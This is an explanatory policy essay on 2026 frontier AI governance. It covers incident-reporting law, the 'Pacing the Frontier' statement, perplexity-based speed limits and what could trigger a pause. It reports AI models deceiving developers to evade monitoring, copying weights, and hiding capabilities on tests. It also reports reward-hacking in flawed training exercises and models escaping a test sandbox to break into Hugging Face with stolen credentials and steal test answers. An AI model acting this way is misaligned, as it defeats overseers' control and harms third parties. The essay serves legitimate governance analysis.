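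California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires more. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include one close to this case, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's similar law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to new regulation there, argues that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent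 incident reporting.

In Europe, the Commission should already know about the model because of its size. The company does not have to report the suspicion as a serious incident, because the act defines such incidents by the harm they cause. If the company has signed the code, it must describe the model's risks to the AI Office by the time of release, and it could hardly justify omitting this one.

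The duties change if the model acts on those thoughts. The table applies if the company has signed the European code and still intends to release the model in the EU.

| What the company finds | Who must be told in the US | Who must be told in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of deceptive thoughts, but no action | Nobody immediately; California in a later summary, if the company's risk assessment covers it | The AI Office, by the time of release |
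| The model deceives staff to avoid monitoring during ordinary work | California within 15 days, if the risk of catastrophe is materially higher | The AI Office, by the time of release |
| The model uses an outside system without permission but does little harm | No general federal duty, though the Super Intelligence Force demands a report | Probably nobody immediately, unless it is a serious security breach |
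| The model copies its weights to an outside server | California, if the deception rule above applies | The AI Office, within five days under the code |

No one who receives these reports has clear authority to order the company to switch the model off. California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company fails to report, but its law does not let the emergency office halt a model. The Super Intelligence Force can ask the company to stop. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act, though there are doubts about using it this way. The Commerce Department could bar the company's foreign employees from using the model, as it did in June. That might disrupt the work enough to stop it for a while, though American employees could legally continue.

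The Commission could ask for information, and might demand safeguards if it could show that the act covers the model. An order to withdraw or recall the model would have no effect yet, because the company has not put it on the market. The Commission's power would be clearest on the day of release, but by then the company might have been using the model for six months to help design its successor.

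## Proposals by AI companies and their staff to slow or cap development in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They neither asked any company to slow down yet nor proposed a particular limit, law or committee.

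In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to one count reproduced by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, about 10 percent of all staff at Anthropic had signed, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate, while hardly anyone from xAI seems to have signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

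On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause development and disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of its code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The companies wanted the government involved because a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less careful rivals. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break competition law, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when signing.

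### The Hugging Face intrusion

A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model on cybersecurity problems. The models found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and steal the test answers.

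Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so a committee that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned of it late.

The intrusion also tested an existing promise to pause. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the company has pledged to stop development at the highest risk level, "critical", until it can build better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the models may have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this, but it deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. That may have been a sensible response, but OpenAI itself was deciding whether its promise to pause applied.

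The statement did not mention the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's call in June shows that concern about automated research predated it. The intrusion probably made the request seem more urgent, and it gave people outside the industry a concrete example. Congressman Josh Gottheimer cited escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic models when he backed the statement in August (Office of Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). He wanted mandatory rules, which the signatories had not requested.

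### Too weak or too strong?

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that engineers with similar doubts about a bridge would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could restrain machines that were rapidly improving themselves.

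Others saw even preparation as a step towards international tyranny, or suspected the signatories of exaggerating their products' power. Mowshowitz defended the mild wording because it let people sign whether or not they thought a slowdown was already necessary. That is a good reason for vague wording, but it makes the signatures weak evidence of how many signatories would vote for a slowdown, even though they show wide support for having the option.

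### From a request for tools to a proposed limit

By September, some signatories wanted more than preparation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that companies could not keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer" because they had not solved alignment or monitoring well enough. Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, reports that Pachocki wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce standards that were still voluntary. The same month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

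On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to keep building smarter AI but set shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, sets out their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

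This proposal resembles the capability ceiling in AI 2040, except that companies rather than governments would agree on it. Work would stop at the limit by default, and any company that wanted to continue would bear the burden of proof. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would judge the safeguards, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

Altman and Brockman were more sceptical of stopping in 2023, when they and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" and that even global surveillance might not be enough. Altman and Brockman now write that they would rather never build it than give up human control. A limit among a few large companies needs much less surveillance than a worldwide ban, but it does not restrict developers who do not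 join.

### How perplexity works

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

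Suppose a text has four tokens, and a model gave the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/64. The model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8, so it was on average as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model might have given the same tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.16, which gives a perplexity of about 1.6. A perfect predictor would score 1.

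Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.04 for the first model and 0.46 for the second. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, in OpenAI's test on its own source code.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the ability to predict text underlies most of what modern AI can do, and that other training methods mainly make use of it. He published OpenAI's perplexity scores even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the scores but noted that they are hard to compare across companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently.

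If another company's model split the text in the example above into two longer tokens and gave the whole text the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 8, the square root of 64. It would look far worse than the first model despite predicting the text equally well. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would fix this, but the companies would also have to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI's test uses private code.

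Altman and Brockman want to limit how far a model exceeds human abilities, which a score also does not measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A committee could therefore set a precise limit without knowing what a model just within it could do.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

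First, loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code and is rewarded for good results. 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on a score of overall capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4o.

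| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. Unlike on most tests, a company would want a worse score. It could change its training so that the loss rose while the model stayed just as capable, and Kaplan thinks this would be very easy.

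The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. A model rewarded in a badly designed exercise can learn to cheat instead of doing the task. Anthropic has thousands of these exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 1.9 years under a perplexity limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov thinks such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, because companies would probably put more effort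 into methods it didn't restrict.

These objections rule out perplexity as the only limit, but it could still be one of several. Kaplan accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength, and would also track the model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### What could trigger a pause?

Any committee that wants to set its conditions for a pause in advance has to choose something to measure.

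| Measure | Main strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Reflects better pretraining methods as well as more compute | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before a run starts | The same amount buys more capability each year |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measure abilities that could cause harm | Give no result until a model exists, and the model may hide what it can do |
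| Share of AI research done by AI | Tracks the process that could make progress uncontrollable | Depends on which tasks the company counts |

Compute is the easiest of these to write into an order. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal, gives the example of a US government request that companies stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. To close a loophole, it counts the compute for both models when a company trains a small model on the output of a larger one. But one METR employee thought perplexity was a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

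A committee could instead limit the compute that companies use to make models more capable, but it is difficult to decide which work counts toward the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. They prefer to exempt some work, including safety research. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because companies would have a reason to relabel their projects as exempt.

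Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring what most people fear. The Frontier Model Forum describes one in which novices attempt simulated steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps. Some developers state in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, much as a clinical trial's monitoring board sets a stopping boundary.

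Models can also score so high on a test that it no longer measures their progress, as happened with Anthropic's tests of automated research. Understanding AI reports that on MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93 percent. A committee that tied a pause to a particular test would need harder replacements ready before models reached the top scores. Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, has warned that capability tests are not on track to do what policymakers expect of them.

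The share of research done by AI is the measure closest to the concern that "Pacing the Frontier" raises. Anthropic's figure for code is more than 80 percent, but writing code is only part of research. A committee could instead measure the share of research tasks that a company's agents complete without help, and order a pause once it reached, say, half.

But agents may do much better at some tasks than others, so their average success rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose they succeed at 80 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs and 30 percent of tasks in writing difficult software. If four fifths of the tasks were monitoring, the overall rate would be 70 percent, and if one fifth were, it would be 40 percent. A company close to the limit could get under it by giving its agents harder work, without making them less capable. An outside body would therefore have to set a fixed list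 of tasks. Even then, the success rate would not show how much faster research was going, because research might still have to wait for people to choose and check the agents' work.

A committee could use the measures at different stages. It could use compute to choose which planned runs to review, track perplexity during pretraining, require capability tests before internal deployment, and check the research share throughout. If crossing any one limit caused a hold, a company would have to game all of them to avoid review, but there would also be more false alarms. If each of four measures had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model, about 34 percent of safe models would face a hold. That seems acceptable if investigators can clear a model in days, but much less so if each review takes months.

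### Who would enforce a limit

"Pacing the Frontier" left enforcement to whatever the international effort produced. Kaplan understands Pachocki to mean that each company could adopt the common perplexity limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Altman linked the idea to the White House accord, which is also voluntary. If a company broke its promise, its competitors could object or break their own promises.

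Outsiders might not find out about a new model, because a company can keep it secret and use it only internally. They would need access to the unfinished model to check its perplexity, and to the company's records to check how it trained the model.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) groups them under five headings: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Evaluators with that access could measure loss themselves and notice if a company had changed its training to make the loss look worse.

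Both companies have also slowed development without a law requiring it. OpenAI said that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei's November essay disclosed a training delay at Anthropic. A company can therefore slow down alone, at least for a while, but neither episode shows that it would do so for as long as a serious problem required, or that its rivals would wait.

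### Are the companies protecting themselves from competitors?

Critics suspect the large AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to serve themselves. A company with thousands of employees can afford audits and safety reports that might bankrupt a start-up. The leading companies might also like a rule that stopped others from overtaking them.

The suspicion is strongest where a proposed restriction would clearly help a company's business. Willison discusses "Pacing the Frontier" alongside a dispute over open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign a letter defending such models. In the company's response, Amodei warned that criminals could use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of someone else's. Such a crackdown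 would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators. The company said it had never advocated a ban on open-weights models.

The programmer O'Callahan (2026), who signed the statement, answers in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he did so because he agrees with it, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because believing the warnings would be disturbing. He may well be right about his colleagues, but people can sincerely support a rule that also favours their employer.

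The terms of a proposed rule are better evidence of whether it would protect leading companies than the motives behind it. A capability ceiling is a poor way to protect a lead, because it stops the leading company first and lets the others catch up. OpenAI also gave its rivals useful information when it published its loss figures. Compulsory audits are easier to criticize as protecting large companies if they apply to every developer, because the cost would weigh most on small companies far from the frontier. Lawmakers could avoid much of that burden by requiring audits only of companies whose models are close to the ceiling.
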